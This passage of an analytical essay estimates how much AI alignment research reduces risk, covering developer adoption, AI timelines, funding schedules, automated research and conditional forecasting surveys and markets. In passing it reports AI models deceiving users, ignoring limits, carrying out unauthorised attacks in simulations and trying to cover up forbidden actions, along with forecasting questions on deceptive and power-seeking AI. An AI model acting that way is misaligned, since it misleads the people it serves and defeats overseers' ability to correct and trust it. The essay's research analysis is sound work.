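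It is less clear how far to raise the estimate. A model that deceives its users and ignores limits is also a worse product, so OpenAI may have given up less revenue than it seems. The company also intends to build future versions on the same base model, so it has only delayed using its investment. We can't infer from this whether OpenAI would accept a permanent 20% loss of performance for a method that helps only in far more capable systems.

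The decision also depended on the tests, since OpenAI would presumably have released a misaligned model that passed them. On the day the news broke, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Withholding a release also does little about risks inside the company, where, as Jackson points out, OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with its own alignment testing and monitoring. An estimate for a method that prevents takeover by a model still in the laboratory requires the probability that developers use the method during internal deployment, which may be lower than the probability that they use it before release.

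OpenAI is only one developer, and Jackson argues that Anthropic might want to take advantage of OpenAI's delay and that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which are behind, have huge incentives to release models despite safety concerns. OpenAI seems to share some of this worry. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that it might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, though Siddiqui reports that agreement could be difficult to reach. In a later proposal, described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. The proposal would require every developer to show that adequate safeguards were in place before passing agreed limits on capability, but it does not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the first check.

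OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If such rules bound every developer, they would make all developers more likely to use a result at once, which matters most when every one of them has to use it. So far these are proposals, so an estimate should weight their effect by the probability that they come into force.

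It therefore makes sense to set *d* separately for each kind of method. For training methods that require few resources, *d* can be high. For measures that delay a release by months, the 2026 evidence supports a substantial probability that one leading company would adopt them and a much lower probability that all its competitors would too. For methods that cause a lasting loss of 10% or more in performance, the main evidence is still Leike's argument that using them would put a developer at a disadvantage in the market, and a low value seems right unless regulation or an agreement changes what developers have to do.

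### Where published models put adoption

Many published models have no separate input for adoption. Cotton-Barratt's formula for problems of unknown difficulty gives only the chance that research succeeds. Multiplying that chance by the addressable risk is correct only if everyone uses the result. If the probability of adoption is 40%, the estimate is 2.5 times too high. If five developers must all adopt the result and each has an independent 40% chance of doing so, the estimate is almost 100 times too high.

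The 2023 microdooms models and Hazem's calculator include adoption implicitly, because they start from the total reduction in risk that the field, or a doubling of its work, would achieve. Anyone who chose that total by imagining successful research, without asking who would use it, has overestimated the effect. But if they already allowed for developers ignoring the research, multiplying by *d* would adjust for adoption twice. The models don't show which of these happened.

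Leaving out adoption also distorts comparisons between projects. In a model that includes only technical success, a method that doubles running costs counts as much as one that adds no cost, as long as both would work. Such a model undervalues engineering that makes a known method cheaper, and it assigns no value to persuading developers to use that method.

Carlsmith's model can lead to the opposite error, counting adoption twice, because its third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than power-seeking ones, already reflects part of the alignment tax. Research that makes safe systems easier to build lowers the probability of this premise. In the earlier example, halving that probability removed 2.6 percentage points of risk. If the halving already accounts for developers who would refuse to use the safer methods, multiplying by an adoption probability of 40% would wrongly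 reduce the benefit to about 1 point.

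## Estimating whether the result will arrive in time

A developer who is willing to pay the alignment tax still needs a finished method to adopt. The timing factor *t* is the probability that the method is ready before the systems it is for, and it depends on two clocks. The first runs until AI systems exist that could cause a catastrophe. The second runs until researchers have finished the work, others have tested it and developers have built it into their systems. If *T* is the time left on the first clock and *L* the time left on the second,

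**t = P(T > L)**

*L* is usually longer than the research project. If an agenda takes four years to produce a method, and developers then need a year to test it and change how they train models, *L* is five years. *T* may run out before the public notices anything, since a model can be dangerous inside the company that trains it.

The formula treats a late result as worthless, which is too strict if the danger lasts for some time. If the risk is spread evenly over the ten years after dangerous systems appear, a result that is two years late can still affect 80% of it.

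### Two views of the first clock

Well-informed people disagree widely about *T*. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said this was at least most of a decade away. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

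They differ mainly over what happens once AI does AI research. Patel argues that developers mostly want recipes that measurably improve training, and that current systems are already very good at problems with checkable answers. Erdil doubts that better software alone, running on a fixed stock of chips, would produce about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil puts the chance of this happening over the next three years at 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest in the conversation, puts it above 50%.

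Neither Patel nor Erdil gives a full probability distribution, so the curves below are only illustrative. Both are log-normal, meaning the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, and both start in December 2026. They treat expert-level AI, full automation and the arrival of dangerous systems as one event, although these could be years apart. The curve for Patel gives that event a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The curve for Erdil gives it a 15% chance within three years and a 50% chance by mid-2040.

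| Time until the result is in use | *t* on the Patel curve | *t* on the Erdil curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 96% |
| 2 years | 59% | 91% |
| 3 years | 34% | 85% |
| 5 years | 12% | 75% |
| 10 years | 1% | 58% |

A five-year agenda that would avert 10 microdooms if it arrived in time averts an expected 1.2 on the Patel curve and 7.5 on the Erdil curve. The two curves barely differ for a one-year project but differ by a factor of nearly 50 for a ten-year project.

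Somebody who finds the two views equally credible gets a *t* of 44% for the five-year agenda, and 86% of that comes from the Erdil curve. They should therefore estimate the other factors in the chain for a world in which AI takes a long time to arrive. The field will probably be much larger by then, so somebody else is more likely to find the same result. If the number of technical staff keeps growing at 21% a year, it will be 2.6 times as large after five years.

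Uncertainty about *L* can raise the estimate. If the agenda is equally likely to need three years or seven, the average *t* on the Patel curve is 19%, compared with 12% if it needs exactly five, because finishing two years early raises *t* more than finishing two years late lowers it. On the Erdil curve, the same uncertainty adds only about one percentage point.

Developers and governments could also delay the arrival of dangerous systems. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily. Christiano goes further and wants a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, without a slowdown, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that within a year there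 will be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. If dangerous systems come a year later and the five-year agenda carries on as before, *t* rises from 12% to 20% on the Patel curve and from 75% to 80% on the Erdil curve. The delay would therefore make the agenda about 70% more valuable in the first case and 6% in the second.

### Which work to do first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds of work should come early if the danger is still decades away. His main reason to wait was what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what will help. Someone could spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that a different part of AI mattered more, that policy would have achieved more, or that mainstream researchers were going to solve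 the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because later researchers would have better tools.

Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. Correcting a misguided movement sooner prevents more wasted effort. People can use training and political influence for longer if they acquire them sooner. Money and recruits can multiply, and Ord suggested that one early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

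Research that must happen in sequence also favours an early start, but Ord was least certain about this factor. The business examples he knew of had time scales of a couple of years at most, which is weak evidence for any particular value of *L* in alignment research.

Ord advised concentrating first on setting the course and building the movement, and leaving most specialist research for later decades. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. For an hour spent on recruitment to become a hundred hours over 30 years, it must grow by about 17% a year. At that rate, an hour spent today would become about nine hours by 2040, but fewer than two in four years. Someone who agrees with Patel should therefore mostly favour research that can start immediately, while someone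 who agrees with Erdil still has good reason to invest in growth.

A whole field can prepare for AI transforming the world either soon or much later. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the evidence cannot pin down when this will happen, and that this uncertainty matters even more for how a community divides its work than for what one person contributes. For example, some people could work on safeguards that are ready within a year while others train researchers who will be able to help only if AI takes longer.

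### How fast to spend

Funders face a similar choice between paying for research now and investing the money to pay for more of it later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model that finds the schedule with the highest chance of success. It imagines one funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and can spend it on research or on influence over developers. Unspent money grows. The research stock *R* changes according to

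**dR/dt = x^η × R^α + λR**

where *x* is yearly spending on research, η sets how quickly returns diminish, α sets whether existing research makes further research easier, and λ is the rate at which old research gains or loses relevance. Cook and Corlouer's best guess for η is 0.3, so doubling the spending produces new research only 23% faster. They set α to zero and assume that research loses 3% of its relevance a year. Influence follows a similar equation, but it fades by about a quarter each year and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

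Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and an S-shaped curve converts preparedness into the probability *Q*(*t*) that AGI arriving at time *t* goes well. The funder maximises

**∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt**

where *p*(*t*) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time *t*, and *d*, here a discount rate of 2% a year, allows for other disasters that would make the work irrelevant. The integral includes the timing factor automatically, because research finished after AGI arrives adds nothing to *Q*.

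The recommended spending for 2022–2030, as a yearly share of the funder's capital, depends on both the median date for AGI and the difficulty of making it safe:

| Difficulty | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2040 | AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The last row gives ranges because the figures differ slightly between parts of the write-up. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year. If the problem is hard and AGI is distant, modest early spending achieves little because the S-curve is flat at the start. The funder should then save until there is enough money to reach the steep part, which there would be no time to do if AGI were close.

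The spending schedule matters most when time is short. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule improves the result by 39% for a problem of medium difficulty and a 2030 median, but by less than 2% for a hard problem and a 2050 median. The best spending rate is higher when the discount rate is higher or the endowment is larger, and lower when the community's capital grows more slowly. The result also improves by 36% if funders learn six months ahead that AGI is coming and can spend 10% of their money in that time.

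The model can also be used to estimate the value of additional money. Adding 10% to the assumed endowment of $4 billion raises the discounted probability of success from 31.7% to 33.2%. If failure means existential catastrophe, that is roughly 37 microdooms per $1 million, compared with 4.3 from the logarithmic curve for a field of 2,000 people. The higher figure provides little independent support for optimism, because it depends on an S-curve that Cook and Corlouer based on two guesses: a 10% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, and how steeply the curve rises.

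Some of the model's inputs are out of date. More than half of the $32 billion in its estimate of funds available to effective altruism belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed a few weeks after publication. A median of 2030 was eight years away in 2022, but the median of the Patel curve is now little more than two years away, which is shorter than any case in the table. Erdil's 2040 is 13 to 14 years away, which falls between the table's first two columns, so the recommended rate for a problem of medium difficulty would be between 12% and 30%.

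A funder who controls only part of the money faces a different problem, because other funders may respond by spending less. The model also handles research by outsiders poorly. Cook and Corlouer think this is probably its biggest weakness, especially for people who expect AGI to take a long time.

In another model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, recommended spending never exceeds 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. That model assigns value to money left over after AGI, while Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about AGI going well, which may explain part of the difference. The post states that its model is not correct. Both models support faster spending under shorter timelines much better than they support any particular percentage.

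Rethink Priorities instead offers donors a rule of thumb. Its *Frequently asked questions* suggests giving at least 2–8% over the entire period before transformative AI, and increasing donations if AGI does not arrive. Read literally, this is a total for the whole period, but if the figure is a yearly rate, it overlaps with the lower results of the two models. Rethink Priorities sees a case for saving because AI may bring large investment returns and new opportunities to give, though markets can crash and donors can lose their motivation. But it thinks donors concerned about AI safety should give more now. This fits the timing factor, because investment returns that come after dangerous systems arrive cannot fund research that was needed before then.

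### When AI does the research

AI that can do research speeds up both alignment work and progress towards dangerous systems. Suppose, with invented figures, that without automation dangerous systems would be eight years away and an alignment agenda would take five years to produce a usable method, leaving three years to spare. After two years, AI takes over both kinds of research and makes them five times faster. The remaining six years of progress towards dangerous systems then take 1.2 years, and the remaining three years of alignment work take 0.6, so the method is ready only about seven months before dangerous systems arrive. If developers need a year to test and install it, and automation does not shorten that year, the method is late. Even without the year of testing, it is late if alignment research becomes only twice as fast while progress towards dangerous systems still becomes five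 times faster.

Forecasts of AI progress such as Patel's already account for automated AI research, so only *L*, the time the alignment result takes to arrive, needs adjusting for automation. If automation cuts *L* from 5 years to 2.6, the probability that the result arrives in time (*t*) rises from 12% to 43% under Patel's forecast.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how far automation had progressed at one company by October. Agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from stronger models. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed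 at 75% of complex inference coding tasks, which involve the software that runs finished models, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

There is also evidence that automation already speeds up whole companies. The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders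 cannot check much of the reasoning.

These results are better evidence about the pace of capability research than about the pace of alignment research. Developers can often measure whether a change makes a model more capable, but it is much harder to tell whether a method will keep a more capable model aligned. OpenAI's staff still criticise the agents' research judgement. Agents have beaten experienced researchers on some alignment failures, but public benchmarks already measured those failures. It therefore seems safer to assume that automation will speed up alignment research less than capability research, except for the parts of an agenda that a computer can score.

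The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A non-profit that matched this use at list prices would spend about $800,000 a year on each researcher, four times the illustrative $200,000 for a researcher-year.

Automation lowers the value of human work that AI could soon redo. If there is a 60% chance that automated researchers will reproduce an agenda's results before anyone needs them, *c* is at least 0.6, and a project that would have averted 10 microdooms averts at most 4. Ord's point about better tools applies here too, but the wait is much shorter.

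Work that makes automated research usable becomes more valuable for the same reason. People need ways to specify alignment problems precisely, detect sabotage or mistakes, and decide which results to trust. Even a field with formal proofs can require a lot of checking. After OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. If trustworthy automated alignment research would lower existential risk by five percentage points, a project that makes such research one percentage point more likely averts 500 microdooms, provided that its results are ready before developers hand alignment research over to AI. The deadline *T* for such a project is that handover, which may come well before dangerous systems do.

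## Asking forecasters how a research milestone would change their estimate

Asking forecasters for the risk with and without a research milestone avoids separate guesses about adoption and timing. The Forecasting Research Institute collected answers of this kind between May 2022 and October 2023. Some of them can't be read as direct estimates of the value of alignment research, even though they look like it, because reaching a milestone is also evidence about how dangerous AI was in the first place.

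### The conditional trees study

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) set out the method in *Conditional Trees*. A conditional tree links an outcome to earlier events, giving the probability of each event and the probability of the outcome if that event happens. The outcome in their study was extinction caused by AI before 2100, defined as in the 2022 tournament.

The team first interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or existential risk, most of them worried (13 put the risk of extinction above 10%), and three were superforecasters. The interviewers asked for events, usually at three successive dates, that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change the person's estimate. By default, they asked for signs of rising risk. The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Fifteen of the 21 experts named an indicator directly about alignment.

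A few of the 75 questions are about research milestones in the strict sense. One asks about major progress by 2027 in interpreting large language models. Another asks by what percentage the leaders of six alignment organisations, if surveyed in 2030, would say research since 2022 had lowered the chance of somebody building unaligned transformative AI before 2100. The second is close to what a donor wants to know, but neither passed the first round of filtering. In that round, eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and five people who knew the concerned experts' views ranked the questions on their behalf. For questions about 2030, these stand-ins' rankings were negatively correlated with the answers that experts later gave, so the team may have dropped questions the experts would have found informative.

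The main survey had thirteen questions, including two popular ones from public forecasting sites. The eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each. The eleven experts each answered three or six randomly chosen questions, so only four to six experts answered any one question. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%. Because every superforecaster was a sceptic and nearly every expert was worried, we can't tell whether differences between the groups come from their outlook or their forecasting skill.

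### How much an answer would tell a forecaster

The team wanted to find questions worth asking, so it needed a measure of how much a forecaster would learn from the answer. An event scores well on this measure if it is reasonably likely and would also change the forecaster's mind. With *U* for extinction and *c* for the event, the value of information is

**VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))**

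KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability *p* has moved from an old one *q*. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't,

**KL(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))**

This is zero if the forecaster's view stays the same. Somebody who is already almost sure that humanity will survive has little left to learn, so the team divided each person's result by the most that person could possibly gain, which is the entropy of *U*:

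**H = −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U))**

The quotient is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average.

One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, and the chance that AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 at 0.5%. If that happened, the forecaster's estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10%. These figures imply a risk of about 0.05% without the event, and the formula gives 25% of the maximum. The other seven superforecasters averaged roughly 0.5% on the same question. The mean of all eight was 3.55%, high enough to rank the question first among those about 2030.

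### What the answers imply about alignment

The table gives five of the questions. Relative risk is the probability of extinction given the event, divided by the unconditional probability. "Information" is the share of the maximum.

| Event | Superforecasters: probability | Relative risk | Information | Experts: probability | Relative risk | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.7% |
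| High AI investment, low safety indicators, by 2070 | 38% | 1.3 | 0.54% | 19% | 4.2 | 10.2% |
| Developers shut down an AI for seeking power by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.0% |
| A leading developer's AI is found to be deceptive by 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting or travel by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.3% |

In this survey, an aligned AGI is a system that meets four conditions. It must score highly on a broad academic exam, on programming problems, and on the best alignment tests available at the time. The median AI safety researcher must also be at least 75% confident that it is aligned rather than pretending to be, and fewer than a tenth of researchers can put the probability below 50%.

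The question on investment and safety combines several conditions and covers the three years after the world's total spending on computing for machine learning passes $1 trillion. In that period, most of an expert panel must strongly agree that alignment looks difficult and that most commercially useful systems would be dangerous, and the US Congress must still mention AI safety far less often than it mentioned Covid in 2021.

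Experts learned far more from the alignment questions than superforecasters did. It is tempting to turn their averages into a value for success. Multiplying 16.8% by 1.5 gives a risk of about 25% if there is no aligned AGI by 2070. The two possibilities have to average out at 16.8%, and the experts gave the bad one a 46% chance, so the risk with an aligned AGI must be

(16.8 − 0.46 × 25.2) ÷ 0.54 = 9.6%

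If that whole gap were due to having an aligned AGI, a programme that raised the probability of aligned AGI by one percentage point would avert about 1,600 microdooms.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that group averages can't simply be combined this way. They computed each person's information score first and then averaged the scores. Putting the group averages into the formula instead gives 4.8% of the maximum for the aligned AGI question, a third of the 14.7% in the table. The relative risks are averages of individual ratios, which one person can dominate. The superforecasters' 13 in the last row averages one person's hundredfold increase with the ratios of seven people whose estimates on the whole did not change. The experts' 4.2 looks similarly skewed. Applied to the group's 16.8%, it implies a 71% risk of extinction if the event happens and 4% if it doesn't. But a relative risk of 4.2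 would put anyone who starts above 24% over 100%, so whoever pulled the average up must have started lower.

Six experts answered the aligned AGI question and five answered the one on investment. The 16.8% is the average of all eleven, so the six may have started from a different average. None of the differences in information between individual questions was statistically significant in either group. The superforecasters' baseline was not very stable. When seven of them took a follow-up survey in early 2024, their average risk estimate was 0.94% instead of 0.25%, after two people had roughly quadrupled their estimates. That shift is larger than most of the changes they had predicted for specific events.

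### A milestone is also a signal

Even a perfect average of a thousand experts' estimates would not measure the effect of research. Suppose, for example, that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard.

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that researchers reach the milestone | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe without it | 10% | 50% |
| Risk of catastrophe with it | 5% | 45% |

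The milestone lowers the risk by 5 percentage points whether alignment is easy (from 10% to 5%) or hard (from 50% to 45%). But a forecaster who hears that researchers have reached it will put the probability that alignment is easy at 80%, so the forecast becomes 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 45%, or 13%. If the forecaster hears that they failed, that probability is 20%, and the forecast becomes 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50%, or 42%. The two forecasts differ by 29 points, nearly six times the milestone's actual effect.

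Statisticians write the probability after seeing *M* as P(U|M), and the probability after somebody brings *M* about from outside as P(U|do(M)). Bringing about the milestone doesn't change how hard alignment is, so the odds that it is easy or hard stay even. The risk is then 25% with the milestone and 30% without it. A donor needs the difference between these two figures, but asking forecasters to suppose that a milestone has happened yields the probabilities after seeing whether *M* happened.

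McCaslin and colleagues wanted good indicators, which need not be causes, and they did not ask interviewees which links were causal. The survey therefore doesn't show how much of the experts' gap between 25% and 10% would be the effect of having an aligned AGI. If the proportion were the same as in the example, the effect would be only about 2.7 points, and one extra percentage point of probability would be worth about 270 microdooms instead of 1,600.

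The superforecasters' 0.8 comes from a different signal. Taken as an effect, it would mean that failing to build an aligned AGI makes humanity safer. The explanation that McCaslin and colleagues suggest is that respondents took "no aligned AGI by 2070" to mean, most likely, no AGI of any kind. Invented figures close to the group's averages reproduce the result:

| By 2070 there is | Probability | Risk of extinction |
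|---|---|---|
| An aligned AGI | 66% | 0.28% |
| No AGI | 30% | 0.1% |
| AGI, but none of it aligned | 4% | 1% |

The overall risk is 0.25%, and the risk if there is no aligned AGI is 0.21%, a relative risk of 0.8. Yet a forecaster with these beliefs thinks alignment matters a great deal, because aligning the AGI in the last row would remove almost three-quarters of its risk.

An event can be evidence of higher risk and also prompt a response that lowers it. The experts thought extinction 1.9 times as likely if AI had shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life by 2030. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, a reader objected that such a scare might reduce the risk by pushing governments and companies to take it seriously. The reply was that the sample was tiny, and that a similar question in the institute's adversarial collaboration had produced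 the opposite result. That question was about AI killing many people or doing enormous damage, and the concerned group expected the response to such an event to lower the risk.

Funding can produce the same reversal. If donors give more to alignment research because models have started to misbehave, spending will be high when risk is high. Forecasters could then assign a higher probability of catastrophe conditional on high spending than on low spending, even if every dollar reduces the risk.

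### Milestones that have come due

The survey of popular questions included one about a specific research success. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a project to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. The same day, NMorrison (2023) opened a Metaculus question, *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*. It would resolve Yes if OpenAI published a blog post, press release or paper expressing very high confidence that it had done so.

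Based on the superforecasters' answers, this question scored 0.28% of the maximum information, the highest of the popular questions but far below the top questions from the interviews. The experts did not rate it. OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team in May 2024. In June 2026, the Metaculus forecast was 1%, based on 218 forecasters, and the question stays open until the end of June 2027. On Manifold, another forecasting site, the market *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research before 2027?* has already resolved to No.

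A research success can score as low as 0.28% and still matter a great deal. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 0.25% and gives the announcement a 1% chance. Even if the announcement would remove the risk entirely, it scores only 0.14% of the maximum, because the estimate can fall by at most 0.25 percentage points. Equally unlikely bad news that raised the risk tenfold would score 2.1%. When a forecaster's initial estimate is low, the measure therefore favours warning signs over research successes. The interviews also favoured warning signs.

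Some of the warning signs may already have appeared. The question about deceptive AI resolves positively if, by 2030, a leading developer publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. Lindsey's account of Claude trying to cover up forbidden actions seems to meet that condition. If so, the superforecasters' average implies that they should now think extinction about three times as likely, while the experts, who mostly expected this, should barely change their estimate. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra less clearly satisfies the question about power-seeking. That question requires a developer to try to disable or destroy a system after behaviour such as autonomous hacking, and OpenAI kept the base model for later use. McCaslin and colleagues proposed surveying the participants again as the questions for 2030 resolve, which would show whether they change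 their estimates as they said they would.

The meaning of a condition can also change over time. The two capability tests in the definition of aligned AGI once looked demanding. The largest GPT-3 model scored 44% on the academic exam, which requires an average of 90%. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode solved about 10% of the programming problems with five attempts at each, while the test requires 90% with one attempt. Current models probably pass both. If no system qualifies by 2070, the most likely reason is therefore no longer that nobody built one capable enough, and a superforecaster who answered today should give a relative risk well above 0.8.

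Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) series invites anyone to forecast extinction, four of the study's indicators, and extinction conditional on each indicator. The four indicators are mass exclusion by AI, revenue from deep learning, the shutdown of a power-seeking system, and a disaster with more than a million deaths that draws an inadequate response. The series does not include aligned AGI, the event from which the experts expected to learn most.

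### Holding the background fixed

A survey can remove a misleading signal by asking about it openly. In the example with easy and hard alignment, the organisers would ask for the risk with and without the milestone in each case, and separately for the probability of each case, *h*. They would then combine the answers as

**P(U|do(M)) = sum over h of P(U|M, h) × P(h)**

Weighting the cases by the forecaster's probabilities before any news of the milestone gives 25% and 30% instead of 13% and 42%. The method works only if the cases capture everything that affects both the milestone and the risk. In a real survey, they would need to cover at least the difficulty of alignment and the date of AGI, and the number of combinations grows quickly. In the follow-up survey of early 2024, superforecasters answered questions about all 16 combinations of four warning signs, so people can manage such a task,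 but McCaslin and colleagues thought it too laborious to give to the experts.

A survey can also specify why the event happens. Forecasters asked to suppose that spending on alignment doubles may wonder whether something alarmed the donors. The stated reason therefore has to be unrelated to how dangerous AI is, such as a donor who knows nothing about AI leaving $1 billion to alignment research. The question should also name the amount, the date and the recipients, since forecasters will otherwise fill them in from whatever future seems most natural to them.

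In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Such an epidemic would be far less severe than an existential catastrophe, but the survey design would carry over to alignment research.

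| Condition | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows are the useful comparison because both suppose the same dangerous capability. The fall of 0.85 percentage points between them therefore cannot come from forecasters treating safeguards as a sign of weaker AI. Comparing the last row with the first would wrongly suggest that safeguards raise the risk. Part of the fall may still reflect other differences, because a world that passes a screening law is probably more careful in other ways too. An equivalent question for alignment would fix the arrival of AGI at, say, 2032, state how hard alignment has turned out to be, and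 ask for the risk with and without a particular method.

The same study shows that a forecast's condition can be met much sooner than experts expect. Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A funder who relied on the experts' forecast and was waiting for that milestone before paying for safeguards would have planned for a date at least five years too late.

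*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, provides some evidence on whether people update as their conditional forecasts imply. In a randomised trial in mid-2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks used in reconstructing a virus, some with language models and some with only the internet. Beforehand, 77 forecasters predicted the results and estimated the probability that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028. The median forecaster expected 27% of the group with language models to complete the three main tasks, and 12% of the other group. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

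Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Thirty left their estimate of the outbreak risk unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also considered hypothetical repeats of the trial with newer models. They put the risk at 0.3% if 5% of the group with language models succeeded and 0.7% if 25% did. A hypothetical difference of 20 points more than doubled their estimate, while a real surprise of about the same size lowered it by a third. The questions differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that people expect results to change their estimates more than they do. If so, conditional forecasts overstate how informative milestones will be, as well as their causal effect.

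Estimates also converged in the second round. By then participants had seen both the trial's results and one another's forecasts, and either could have caused the convergence.

### Whether markets can supply the causal figure

In a conditional prediction market, people bet on an outcome and get their stakes back unless a specified condition is met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a form of government called futarchy that would choose policies by comparing such markets. A funder could choose between research agendas the same way. The bets would be on some measurable sign of safety, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct.

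Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that prices in conditional prediction markets give P(A|B) when a decision needs P(A|do(B)). The example closest to existential risk is a market on nuclear war, conditional on President Trump ordering a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider whether the order itself could lead to war. They would also infer from it that the president was in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things, and the price would reflect both. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the general point in 2015.

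Promising to follow the market does not solve this. Suppose a funder will back whichever of two agendas has the higher price. Researchers know that agenda A has a 60% chance of working. Agenda B rests on a single idea and will work if that idea is right and fail if it is wrong. A trader gives the idea a 59% chance of being right. The trader thinks A is the better bet for the funder but should offer more for B. If B's idea is wrong, other traders may find out and push its price down, which cancels the market for B and returns the trader's stake. If the idea is right, they push the price up, the funder backs B, and the trader profits. Dynomight, whose version of this example uses two coins, also proves that no other payout rule can make traders always bid their true beliefs when low prices cancel the market.

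Hanson acknowledged in 2013 that prices can mislead when decision-makers know something the traders do not. But he treats the problem as limited, as in the title of Overcoming Bias' reply to Dynomight, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. In an exchange with Dynomight, he argued that prices will converge on whichever conditional estimate makes the most money, and that decisions should use that estimate. Dynomight had asked whether that estimate is causal, and Hanson declined to say.

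Another commenter gave a more specific defence. A trader can safely overbid for an unlikely option only while the bid will probably be cancelled. Once the option is close to winning, the trader will probably have to keep the overpriced bet, so prices are less distorted for the options most likely to be chosen. On this view, the market may still pick the best agenda even if its prices for the others are wrong. That would be enough for a funder who only has to choose an agenda, but estimating how far an agenda lowers the risk requires accurate prices, including the price for leaving it unfunded.

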